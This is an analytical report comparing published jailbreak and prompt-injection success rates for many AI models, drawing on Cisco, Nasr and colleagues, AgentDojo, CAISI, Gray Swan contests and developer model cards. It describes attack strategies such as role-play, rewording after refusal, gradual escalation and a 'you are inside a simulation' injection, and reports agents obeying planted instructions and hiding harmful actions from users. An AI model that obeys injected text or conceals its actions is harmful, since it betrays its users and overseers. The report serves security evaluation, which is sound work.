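| | SPLX, GPT-5 | Jordà, GPT-5 | FAR.AI, GPT-5 | Pliny, Fable 5 | Pliny, Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | "GPT-5" only | gpt-5-chat | Pre-release | Disputed | Not given |
| Interface and settings | Type of system prompt | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
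| Conversation | One example | Redacted excerpt | Withheld at first | Screenshots | Screenshots |
| Attempts | Over 1,000 scenarios per configuration | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Answer correct? | Not given | Not given | Not given | Public information, says Anthropic | Not checked |
| Still works? | Not retested | Not retested | Mitigated before launch | Not known | Not known |

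Only SPLX reports enough attempts to estimate a rate, but it omits its prompts and doesn't explain its scoring, so the rate is hard to check. FAR.AI's report gives few details, but OpenAI had a chance to examine the attack and acted on it, which is better confirmation than a screenshot.

Testers have good reason to leave out the conversation, since publishing a working jailbreak helps anyone who wants to misuse the model. They can still publish the version, settings and number of attempts, and share the conversation privately with the developer and an independent expert. Moussouris assessed Amazon's report on that basis. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The company still decides which submissions count, so a researcher who expects a dispute would do well to send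 a copy to someone else.

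## Fifteen closed models tested with single messages and with conversations

Some of the launch-week jailbreaks of GPT-5 and Grok 4.5 took place over a conversation, but the people who published them did not count their failed attempts. Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026) counted theirs in *Proprietary Problems*, which reported attacks on fifteen closed models from five developers. Depending on the model, single-message attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and attacks over a conversation succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time. A model's result on one test poorly predicted its result on the other.

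### Cisco's two tests

Cisco sent each model 2,006 adversarial messages with no follow-up, a far larger sample than the 50 requests it had used on DeepSeek-R1. It also ran about 466 multi-turn attacks on each model, in which the attacker adapted to the model's replies. These attacks used five strategies:

- giving the model a role or persona to play
- leaving the purpose of a request ambiguous or misleading
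- rewording a request after the model refuses it
- splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts
- escalating gradually from harmless questions

Averaged over all the models, success rates ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart, so success depended much more on the model than on the strategy.

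The models had none of the system prompts or filters a finished product would add. Conley and Chang do not name the grader or say how much of the grading was automatic. They used the success labels already in Cisco's data and did not recheck them.

The table covers the nine models for which the paper gives both rates or the difference between them. The last column, explained below, is calculated from those figures.

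| Model | Single message | Conversation | Change, in points | Equivalent number of single messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 | 2.1 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 | 0.4 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 | 0.3 |
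| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 | 5.3 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 | 0.2 |

Four other Claude models failed on at most 3.64% of single messages and on 12.97% to 16.20% of attacks in conversation. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano failed on 12.18% and 12.61% of attacks in conversation. With about 466 attacks per model, the margin of error at these levels is roughly three points either way, so the six models between 11% and 14% can't be ranked.

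The conversation rates are the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of harmful goals achieved. Cisco's counts suggest that it tried nearly all of the five strategies on each of about 97 goals per model. An attacker who tried all five could achieve a larger share of the goals than the rate implies. For Nova 2 Lite, 7.89% of attacks succeeded, so between 8% and 38% of the goals could have been achieved at least once, depending on how often different strategies succeeded on the same goal.

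### Why most rates rose

Conley and Chang argue that tests with single messages miss much of the danger, because real attackers persist, rephrase and escalate. Each message in a conversation can look harmless by itself, so a model that judges only the latest one may miss where the conversation is heading.

A conversation also gives the attacker more attempts. Suppose that a single message succeeds with probability s and a conversation with probability m. The number k of independent single messages that would give the same chance of at least one success satisfies

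1 − (1 − s)^k = m, so k = ln(1 − m) ÷ ln(1 − s)

For GPT-5.4, k is about ten, so an attacker would get the same ninefold increase from about ten independent tries with single messages. Conversations in an earlier Cisco study averaged five to ten turns. If the new conversations were about as long, extra attempts could account for most of the increases in the table.

This calculation doesn't prove that they do, because attempts at one goal are not independent and the two tests used different sets of requests. To isolate the effect of conversation, Cisco would have to give the single-message attacker as many fresh attempts at each goal as the conversational attacker gets turns. The answer would matter to a company choosing a defence, because blocking an account after repeated refusals works against persistence but does little against a conversation in which the model never refuses.

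Reasoning seems to help specifically with conversations. Switching it on cut Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate by 10 percentage points for single messages and by 45 points in conversations. If k had stayed at 5.1, the lower failure rate per message would have produced a conversation failure rate of about 75%, but the actual rate was 43.47%. A model that reviews the exchange before answering may be better at noticing where it is heading.

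### Why the Nova models went the other way

In principle, an attacker who can hold a conversation should do at least as well as one who sends a single message, because they could send that message and stop. The lower rates for Amazon's Nova models in conversations therefore mean that Cisco's conversations were weaker attacks on those models than its single messages.

Cybersecurity Dive described Nova 2 Lite as the best performer because it had the lowest failure rate in conversations, although it failed on a third of single messages. The site reported that none of the five developers immediately responded to a request for comment.

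Conley and Chang don't explain the reversal, but their method suggests possible causes. Cisco chose its single messages partly for their high success rates, and the models' failures cluster in a few templates. One template based on impersonation worked 37.50% of the time across all models. The Nova models may be especially vulnerable to such templates, which an attacker improvising a conversation may not use.

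The subjects also differed. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest failure rates among single messages, while the conversations included goals such as murder and extracting hidden prompts. A model that swears on request but refuses to help with a killing would look worse on the single-message test.

Filters are another possibility. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who describe the method behind Cisco's public leaderboard, warn that some cloud providers apply filters that testers can't switch off. A filter that reads the whole conversation might catch an attack that builds up gradually. Cisco doesn't report whether this happened with Nova.

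Less capable models may also lose track of a long attack or fail to produce anything harmful at the end of it. Consistent with this, conversational attacks succeeded about half as often against GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano as against the full GPT-5.4. But they succeeded at least as often against Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of Anthropic's models in the test, as against Claude Opus 4.5, so size can't fully explain the differences.

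Cisco's leaderboard weights the two tests equally, so Nova 2 Lite would resist 79% of attacks, which Cisco classes as "good". But an attacker can choose the method that works better, and the model resists 66% of single-message attacks, which is only "fair".

### The open-weight models

Six months earlier, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, had run a similar pair of tests on eight open-weight models. They sent each model 1,024 single messages, then pursued 96 goals in conversation using the same five strategies.

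| Model | Single message | Conversation | Equivalent number of single messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 16.70% | 87.02% | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 12.70% | 86.18% | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 8.0 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.35% | 54.20% | 11.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | 7.42% | 48.36% | 8.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6.35% | 39.66% | 7.7 |
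| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.8 |

All eight models did worse in conversations than with single messages. For four of them, k is more than ten, which is above the average length of Cisco's conversations, so extra attempts alone probably don't explain their results.

The average conversation rate was 64% for these models and about 28% for the fifteen closed ones. The comparison is rough because Cisco used different sets of single messages in the two studies and may have changed the conversations too. Five of the closed models were also versions of Claude. The groups overlap, since gpt-oss-20b and Gemma did better than Gemini 3 Pro and both configurations of Grok.

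GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, conducted the conversations and graded them. A stronger attacker might have succeeded more often, and grading errors could have moved the rates either way. The sample size is also unclear. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations across all the models, or about 12 for each model and strategy. But one strategy has a success rate of 94.78% against Mistral Large-2, which requires at least 115 conversations, so 499 may be the number per model.

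Chang and colleagues link large gaps to developers that put capability first, and attribute Gemma's small gap to Google's attention to safety. But Gemini 3 Pro, also from Google, had the largest increase of the closed models. Gemma 3 1B has only about a billion parameters, so its low conversation rate may reflect limited ability as much as safety training. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that no model is safe without added guardrails.

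### What the developers had measured

The closest match between a developer's figure and one of Cisco's is for gpt-oss-20b. The model scored between 0.960 and 0.982 in OpenAI's jailbreak test, a failure rate of 1.8% to 4.0%. Cisco's failure rates were 6.35% for single messages and 39.66% for conversations. Chang and colleagues say their results aligned closely with OpenAI's scores, which is roughly true for single messages, but the conversation rate is about 10 to 22 times OpenAI's.

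xAI's answer rate for Grok 4.1 with reasoning off was lower still, at 0.00 with a jailbreak added. xAI used single-turn requests and tested the main Grok 4.1, while Cisco tested the Fast version. The two sets of results therefore don't contradict each other. Microsoft's warning about jailbreaks of the Fast version supports Cisco's low ranking of it, though not the exact rate.

For GPT-5.2, OpenAI reused its GPT-5 test of known jailbreaks but removed cases that all its models handled safely. GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than its predecessor and GPT-5.2 Instant did worse, partly because of grading errors. Conley and Chang list the model only as GPT-5.2, so it is unclear whether their 4.74% and 23.50% should be compared with OpenAI's results for Thinking or for Instant.

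Cisco's complaint that safety benchmarks rely on single messages is only partly true of OpenAI, which was using test conversations with several rounds of messages by the time of GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also describes mental health tests in which simulated users hold adversarial conversations with the model. But OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policy. A conversation with nine acceptable replies and one harmful reply would score 90%, while Cisco would presumably count it as a successful attack.

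### Twelve defences that had passed fixed tests

An adaptive attacker can also start over with each attempt, using what earlier attempts revealed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied this method to twelve published defences, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, achieved rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

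The automated attacks proposed candidates, scored the results, and kept and revised the promising ones. Some used search guided by a language model, some trained an attacking model through reinforcement learning, and one used the target model's internal calculations. More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. The team checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers sometimes learn to fool the grader instead of the target.

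One jailbreak defence, a system prompt optimised to block attacks, let through 98% of requests from HarmBench. The other, which trains the model against harmful answers, let through 100%.

The prompt-injection results show that a fixed test can miss attacks that would succeed. The table compares one standard attack with an adaptive search of up to 800 tries per scenario. The median is for the number of tries before the first success, excluding scenarios where the search failed.

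| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | Median tries | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Median tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
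| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Anyone who added a defence to this model and ran only the fixed test could have credited the defence with a zero success rate that the model had already achieved without it.

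A fixed test measures the average success of the attacks on a list:

(1/n) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the success rate of attack i. An adaptive attacker looks for the highest success rate among all possible attacks, including ones nobody has written yet. A developer who trains or tunes a defence on the listed attacks can push the average towards zero without changing that maximum. SplxAI's hardened prompt for Grok 4 had this problem.

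Nasr and colleagues cite xAI's Grok 4 card as an example of a test that reuses known jailbreaks. Their criticism applies to any such test, including the static part of OpenAI's test. A high failure rate on known attacks is still a bad sign, because reusing them takes no skill, but a low rate is much weaker evidence of safety.

The same results show that some defences helped. Spotlighting cut the adaptive success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting, such as Spotlighting, offer no improvement over an undefended model. With 80 scenarios, the difference is too large for the choice of scenarios alone to explain, but the search varies a good deal between runs, so the test needs repeating. PIGuard, a filter, reduced the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%. Few businesses would accept its effect on legitimate work,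 though, because it also cut the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

### Thirty attacks on each request

Three months later, a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai compared fixed benchmarks with attacks on the same models. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 30 jailbreak methods to each of 100 harmful requests from public sets. Some methods used fixed templates and others adapted over a conversation.

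| Model | Safe on benchmarks | Safe answers under attack | Requests safe against all 30 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.59% | 54.26% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06% | 41.17% | 2% |
| Doubao 1.8 (ByteDance) | 82.09% | 31.43% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) | 80.19% | 33.42% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.60% | 46.39% | 4% |

Grok 4.1 Fast ranked last on the benchmarks and second under attack. Templates had limited success overall. The adaptive conversations kept working on every model, which is consistent with Cisco's results.

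The benchmark column shows the average score on five tests, one of which measures social bias. Without that test, Qwen3-VL would rise from fourth place to second, at 89%. Ma and colleagues also used another Qwen model to remove easy questions from three of the tests, including the one on bias. This may have left questions that Qwen models are unusually likely to get wrong, and so lowered Qwen3-VL's score.

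The figures under attack depend heavily on the graders. An automated grader classed 80.76% of GPT-5.2's answers as refusals but only 54.26% as safe. At least 26.5% of the answers must therefore have counted as both refusals and unsafe:

80.76 + (100 − 54.26) − 100 = 26.5

Ma and colleagues explain that a model can refuse and then supply harmful content anyway. More than a quarter of answers is a surprisingly large share to follow this pattern, and the grader may have marked some refusals as unsafe because they repeated material from the request.

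For the last column, the team used the grader that came with each attack. A request counts as broken if even one of 30 attempts succeeds, so grading errors add up quickly. If the graders wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, independently, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%, of requests. The low figures in this column are believable given the other evidence, but the exact values are uncertain.

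With images, GPT-5.2 was safe 92.14% of the time on ordinary benchmarks and 97.24% on adversarial ones. The adversarial examples were all fixed in advance, because generating new attack images for each model would have been slow and unstable. Ma and colleagues say it is reasonable to expect GPT-5.2 to resist adaptive image attacks too. But GPT-5 Mini scored perfectly on a fixed attack and then failed in 75% of scenarios, which is a good reason to doubt that.

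### Success rates and attackers' budgets

For GPT-5.2 alone, outside testers have published success rates from under 5% to 94%. One set of these rates comes from *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025), which the testing company Promptfoo ran on the model's release day.

| Tester | What the attacker did | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Baseline requests | 4.3% |
| Conley and Chang | One adversarial message | 4.74% |
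| Conley and Chang | One strategy in a conversation | 23.50% |
| Ma and colleagues | 30 attacks, averaged over all answers | 45.74% |
| Promptfoo | Single-turn jailbreak strategies | 61.0% |
| Promptfoo | Multi-turn jailbreak strategies | 78.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | 30 attacks, counting any success | 94% |

The testers used different requests and graders, so effort doesn't explain all of this range. But a developer could fairly object that almost any model will fail if the attacker has enough time, and that a high success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it took. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors could defeat it within a day.

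That standard suits a defence whose makers claim it is robust. A company running a chatbot may care more about how many attempts an attack takes, because each failed attempt is a chance to detect the attacker. MELON nearly doubled the median number of attempts against GPT-5 Mini, from 58 to 110. If a service suspended accounts after 20 suspicious attempts, most such attacks would fail on a single account, though an attacker with several accounts could continue.

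Testers could avoid much of this dispute by publishing success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts, along with the cost. OpenAI already reports its adaptive tests of GPT-6 Astra by the number of attempts allowed. But attempts by different attackers are not equivalent. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 tries. Yet only about 1% of the contestants' submissions worked against GPT-5 with MELON's protection and a medium reasoning setting. The contest was open to anyone, and many of those submissions may have come from beginners or from people sending the same text repeatedly.

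## AI agents tested with fixed and with new prompt injections

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, ten of which aimed to stop prompt injection. Prompt injection threatens AI agents, which are models that use email, a browser or other tools on someone's behalf. Developers publish figures for how often injections succeed against their own agents. These range from a fraction of a percent to well over half, depending on who wrote the attacks and how many tries the attacker got.

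Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a restaurant's reviews, and one reviewer has written that any AI reading the page should finish with a joke about soup. If the agent adds the joke, it has obeyed the reviewer instead of the user. A criminal would ask for a password or a payment instead. The trick can work because the agent receives both its instructions and the reviews as text, and language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*.

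### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the public test suite that Debenedetti and colleagues built, simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, using invented data. The user gives the agent a task, and the test plants an attacker's instruction in material the agent has to read, such as an email or a file. For example, the user might want the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, while the attacker wants the most expensive hotel in Paris.

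The first version paired every user task with every attacker's task in the same setting:

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker's tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The suite has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

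The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. Ordinary code checks this by inspecting the simulated accounts afterwards, for instance to see whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a model because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a model grading it. AgentDojo therefore avoids most of the grading disputes that affect tests of harmful answers.

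The test suite by Debenedetti and colleagues leaves the attacker's wording open. They supplied some general-purpose injections, which succeeded against the best agents of 2024 less than 25% of the time, but they expected others to add stronger ones.

An agent can also get a good security score by being incompetent. In 2024, more capable models were easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions. AgentDojo therefore also measures how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack.

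xAI reported AgentDojo success rates of 0.05 for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 0.01 without it. Five months later xAI reported 0.33 for Grok 4.20. If the company ran the original 629 pairs once each, the number of successful attacks rose from about 31 to about 208. But neither model card names the injection, the number of attempts or the share of user tasks that the agent completed.

xAI doesn't explain the increase. Under both sets of results it printed the same sentence, which credits its safety training with the ability to "greatly improve the adversarial robustness of our system". Perhaps xAI switched to a stronger injection or a newer version of the suite. Or the model may really have become easier to hijack, which would fit with xAI's finding that Grok 4.20 was more obedient to hostile system prompts. Without the name of the attack, an outsider can't tell which.

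### New attacks on the same model

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, shows how much test results depend on the choice of attack. The test used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has long since been replaced. That model was among the best at resisting the injections that came with AgentDojo, and the strongest of these injections succeeded only 11% of the time.

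Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new injections for this particular model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the Workspace tasks and tested them on held-back tasks, so the results can't come from tailoring the attacks to the test tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target system.

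With the same model, suite and scoring method, a better attack raised the success rate sevenfold. A developer who published the 11% figure would have reported AgentDojo's result correctly but given customers a poor idea of what a determined attacker could do.

CAISI also fixed bugs in the suite and added more damaging goals: running a program from an untrusted address, copying a user's files in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The new attacks often succeeded at these too.

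CAISI also tried each attack 25 times on five attacker's tasks of varying severity. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had the same independent 57% chance of working, success within 25 attempts would have been practically certain, so some attacks must have kept failing. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately. An average also gives the same weight to sending a stranger a harmless email, which does little damage, and running a malicious script, which may give the attacker control of the user's computer.

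### 464 attackers and thirteen models

In late 2025, Gray Swan, a company that sells AI red-teaming, asked the public to invent new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

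The contestants attacked agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. They didn't know which model was which, so they couldn't single out a company. They could read the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers seldom have. But they got only one injection per conversation and couldn't follow up on the agent's reply. Most of the models had reasoning switched off.

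The rules for counting an attack as successful were stricter than AgentDojo's. In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and also conceal it in its final reply to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts and also concealed it in just over half of those. Its attack success rate was therefore 8.5%, but would have been roughly 16% under AgentDojo's rule. For Opus 4.5, the published figures imply a rate of about 2% under that rule instead of 0.5%.

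The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per submission. Contestants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted a quarter of their attempts. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. The lower figure is probably closer to the true success rate, since contestants had little reason to hold back an attack that seemed to have worked.

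Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, but after about 12,000 attempts, contestants had still beaten it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped design the scenarios, and their staff are among the paper's co-authors. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did better than most. But the models had anonymous names, which makes it hard to see how the companies could have steered the attackers, and staff of CAISI and the UK institute are also co-authors.

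### Attacks that carry over

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model. One family of nearly identical injections, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks exploit weaknesses in how models in general follow instructions.

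The one-way transfer helps explain how a model can do well on a public suite and still be beaten in a competition. A suite that has been public for two years consists largely of attacks that worked on older models. A newer, stronger model may resist nearly all of them, but this is weak evidence that it would resist attacks written for it. A suite's score is also an average, while a single working injection was enough to beat a model in the competition.

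Developers can widen the gap by training on the attacks they test with. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used its injections to train GPT-5.6. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red's injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*). It also said that its latest model had saturated several of its older injection tests, scoring above 97% (The Hacker News, 2026). But when Anthropic tested Sol with attacks from a later round of Gray Swan's competition, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time.

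For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published its own result and an outside one in the same system card. GPT-Red succeeded on 0.21% of attempts. On Gray Swan's attacks, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%. If the attempts were independent, a rate of 0.21% could produce at most

1 − 0.9979^15 ≈ 3.1%

and less than that if some scenarios were harder than others. To reach 8.5%, Gray Swan's attacks must have succeeded at least 0.6% of the time on a single attempt, nearly three times OpenAI's own rate. So the extra attempts explain only part of the difference. The rest presumably comes from attacks that Astra had not trained against, even though Gray Swan tested the model with safeguards on.

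### One attempt, fifteen or two hundred

The table lists the main figures from developers' 2025 and 2026 documents. Shade is an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Where tests allowed several attempts, the rate is the chance that at least one succeeds. For Shade, it is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Attacks | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, reasoning | AgentDojo, injection not named | not given | 5% |
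| Grok 4.20 | AgentDojo, injection not named | not given | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, reasoning | Shade, 40 coding scenarios | 200 | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
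| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 8.5% |

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports that attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time in one test and that an attacker succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios in another. Anthropic could accurately cite the first figure and a critic the second. Neither test included Anthropic's extra safeguards. With a filter that inspects incoming material for injections, the attacker succeeded in four scenarios instead of 13.

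Opus 4.5, an earlier Claude model, gave way more often to the same set of attacks when attackers had more attempts. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Decoder doesn't specify which of two Anthropic charts it used. One covers only instructions hidden in outside material, while the other also includes jailbreaks and attacks typed in by the user, so the figures may not measure prompt injection alone.

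A rate per attempt also doesn't show how many scenarios the successful attacks came from. With reasoning on, Shade's attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.56% of the time in coding and 0.54% in computer use. The successful coding attacks were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while all the successful computer-use attacks (about 15 out of 2,800 attempts) came from one scenario of 14. A company could perhaps fix that one weakness, but fixing 13 would take more work.

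"Adaptive" can also mean different things. For the coding test, Anthropic let Shade refine its attacks on earlier models and then used it against Opus 5. This is harder than a test using an old public list of attacks, but CAISI's experiment suggests that an attacker who had practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. Gray Swan's 15 attempts use attacks that contestants have already written, so they measure the effect of repeated attempts by an attacker who doesn't learn from them.

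An attack success rate of zero may not last. Anthropic gave Shade 200 attempts at each computer-use scenario against Opus 4.5 with reasoning on, and none succeeded. It concluded that it needed stronger attacks. Against the next model, Opus 4.6, the success rate in a similar setting was 78.6% after 200 attempts. The newer model may have been more vulnerable, or Anthropic may have made the test much harder, as it had said it would.

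In early 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published prompt injection results by number of attempts, but OpenAI had not for GPT-5.2, nor had Google for Gemini 3. OpenAI has since published rates for 1, 10 and 15 attempts in the GPT-6 Astra card. xAI's April 2026 card still gave a single rate without the number of attempts.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's headline figures aren't comparable, even though both companies now use Gray Swan's attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Anthropic used attacks from the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI added some from April. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% come from those two different sets, so the ratio between them doesn't measure the difference in safety. Gray Swan had held six rounds by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection.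 New rounds keep the attacks current but make older scores harder to compare with newer ones.

These rates don't measure the chance that a real agent will be hijacked on a given day. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, discusses a public challenge in which people emailed about 6,000 injections to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them failed. If those attempts were independent and typical of what the assistant would face, the true success rate would be at most about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. Willison still advises against using an agent wherever an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

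## Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reported as robust and cheaply broken

In July 2026, SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 complied with only 0.73% of harmful requests under attack. The same month, FAR.AI found hundreds of attacks that each got Grok 4.5 to answer at least three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as explosives or hacking. Many of these attacks also worked on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies' tests ran Grok at its high reasoning setting and measured compliance with harmful requests, so their results come closer to a direct contradiction than those in the disputes over Grok 4 and GPT-5.

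### SpaceXAI's figures

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) came out six days after the model and its reported launch-day jailbreak. The weapons rates in the table are calculated from the refusal rates in the card.

| Requests | Jailbreak added | Share answered |
|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests in six languages | No | 1.1% |
| Biological weapons | No | 2.1% |
| Chemical weapons | No | 3.3% |
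| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No | 2.1% |
| Harmful and dual-use hacking | No | 7.8% |
| Requests the model should refuse, subjects not given | Yes | 0.73% |

SpaceXAI concludes that Grok 4.5 "stays robust" under "intense adversarial pressure". The company's attacks included recent and newly observed techniques, in single messages and in conversations, placed in either the user's message or the system prompt. The company doesn't say how many attacks or requests it used. It ran the weapons tests with all safeguards on, but doesn't specify the configuration for the jailbreak test.

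The answer rate with jailbreaks is the lowest in the table. If SpaceXAI used the same general requests in both tests, adding a jailbreak cut the rate from 1.1% to 0.73%. xAI's results for Grok 4.1 had the same oddity, possibly for the same reasons, though the jailbreak test may just have used requests that were easier to refuse. An attacker could succeed more often than 0.73% of the time, because plain requests about chemical weapons succeeded more than four times as often.

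SpaceXAI published the card on 14 July and a revised version on 20 July. Both are online and give identical refusal and jailbreak rates, but they describe some tests differently. The first version labels the 7.8% as compliance with harmful hacking requests, and the second adds that the set included borderline and dual-use requests.

According to the first version, SpaceXAI also ran a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge with safeguards on. The second version lists the same scores but describes the safeguards as off, so one description is wrong unless the safeguards made no difference. In the revision, Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each have the same scores on a web research test as on an unrelated database test, which looks like a copying error. These discrepancies are a reason to want a more precise description of the configuration behind the 0.73% figure, though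 they don't show that the figure is wrong.

### How FAR.AI built its attacks

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe FAR.AI's test in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request by themselves, for example inside a story or an unfinished document. Another 21 add pressure or context, such as a false claim of authority. The rest are 17 ways of changing the form of the text and six fixed follow-up messages.

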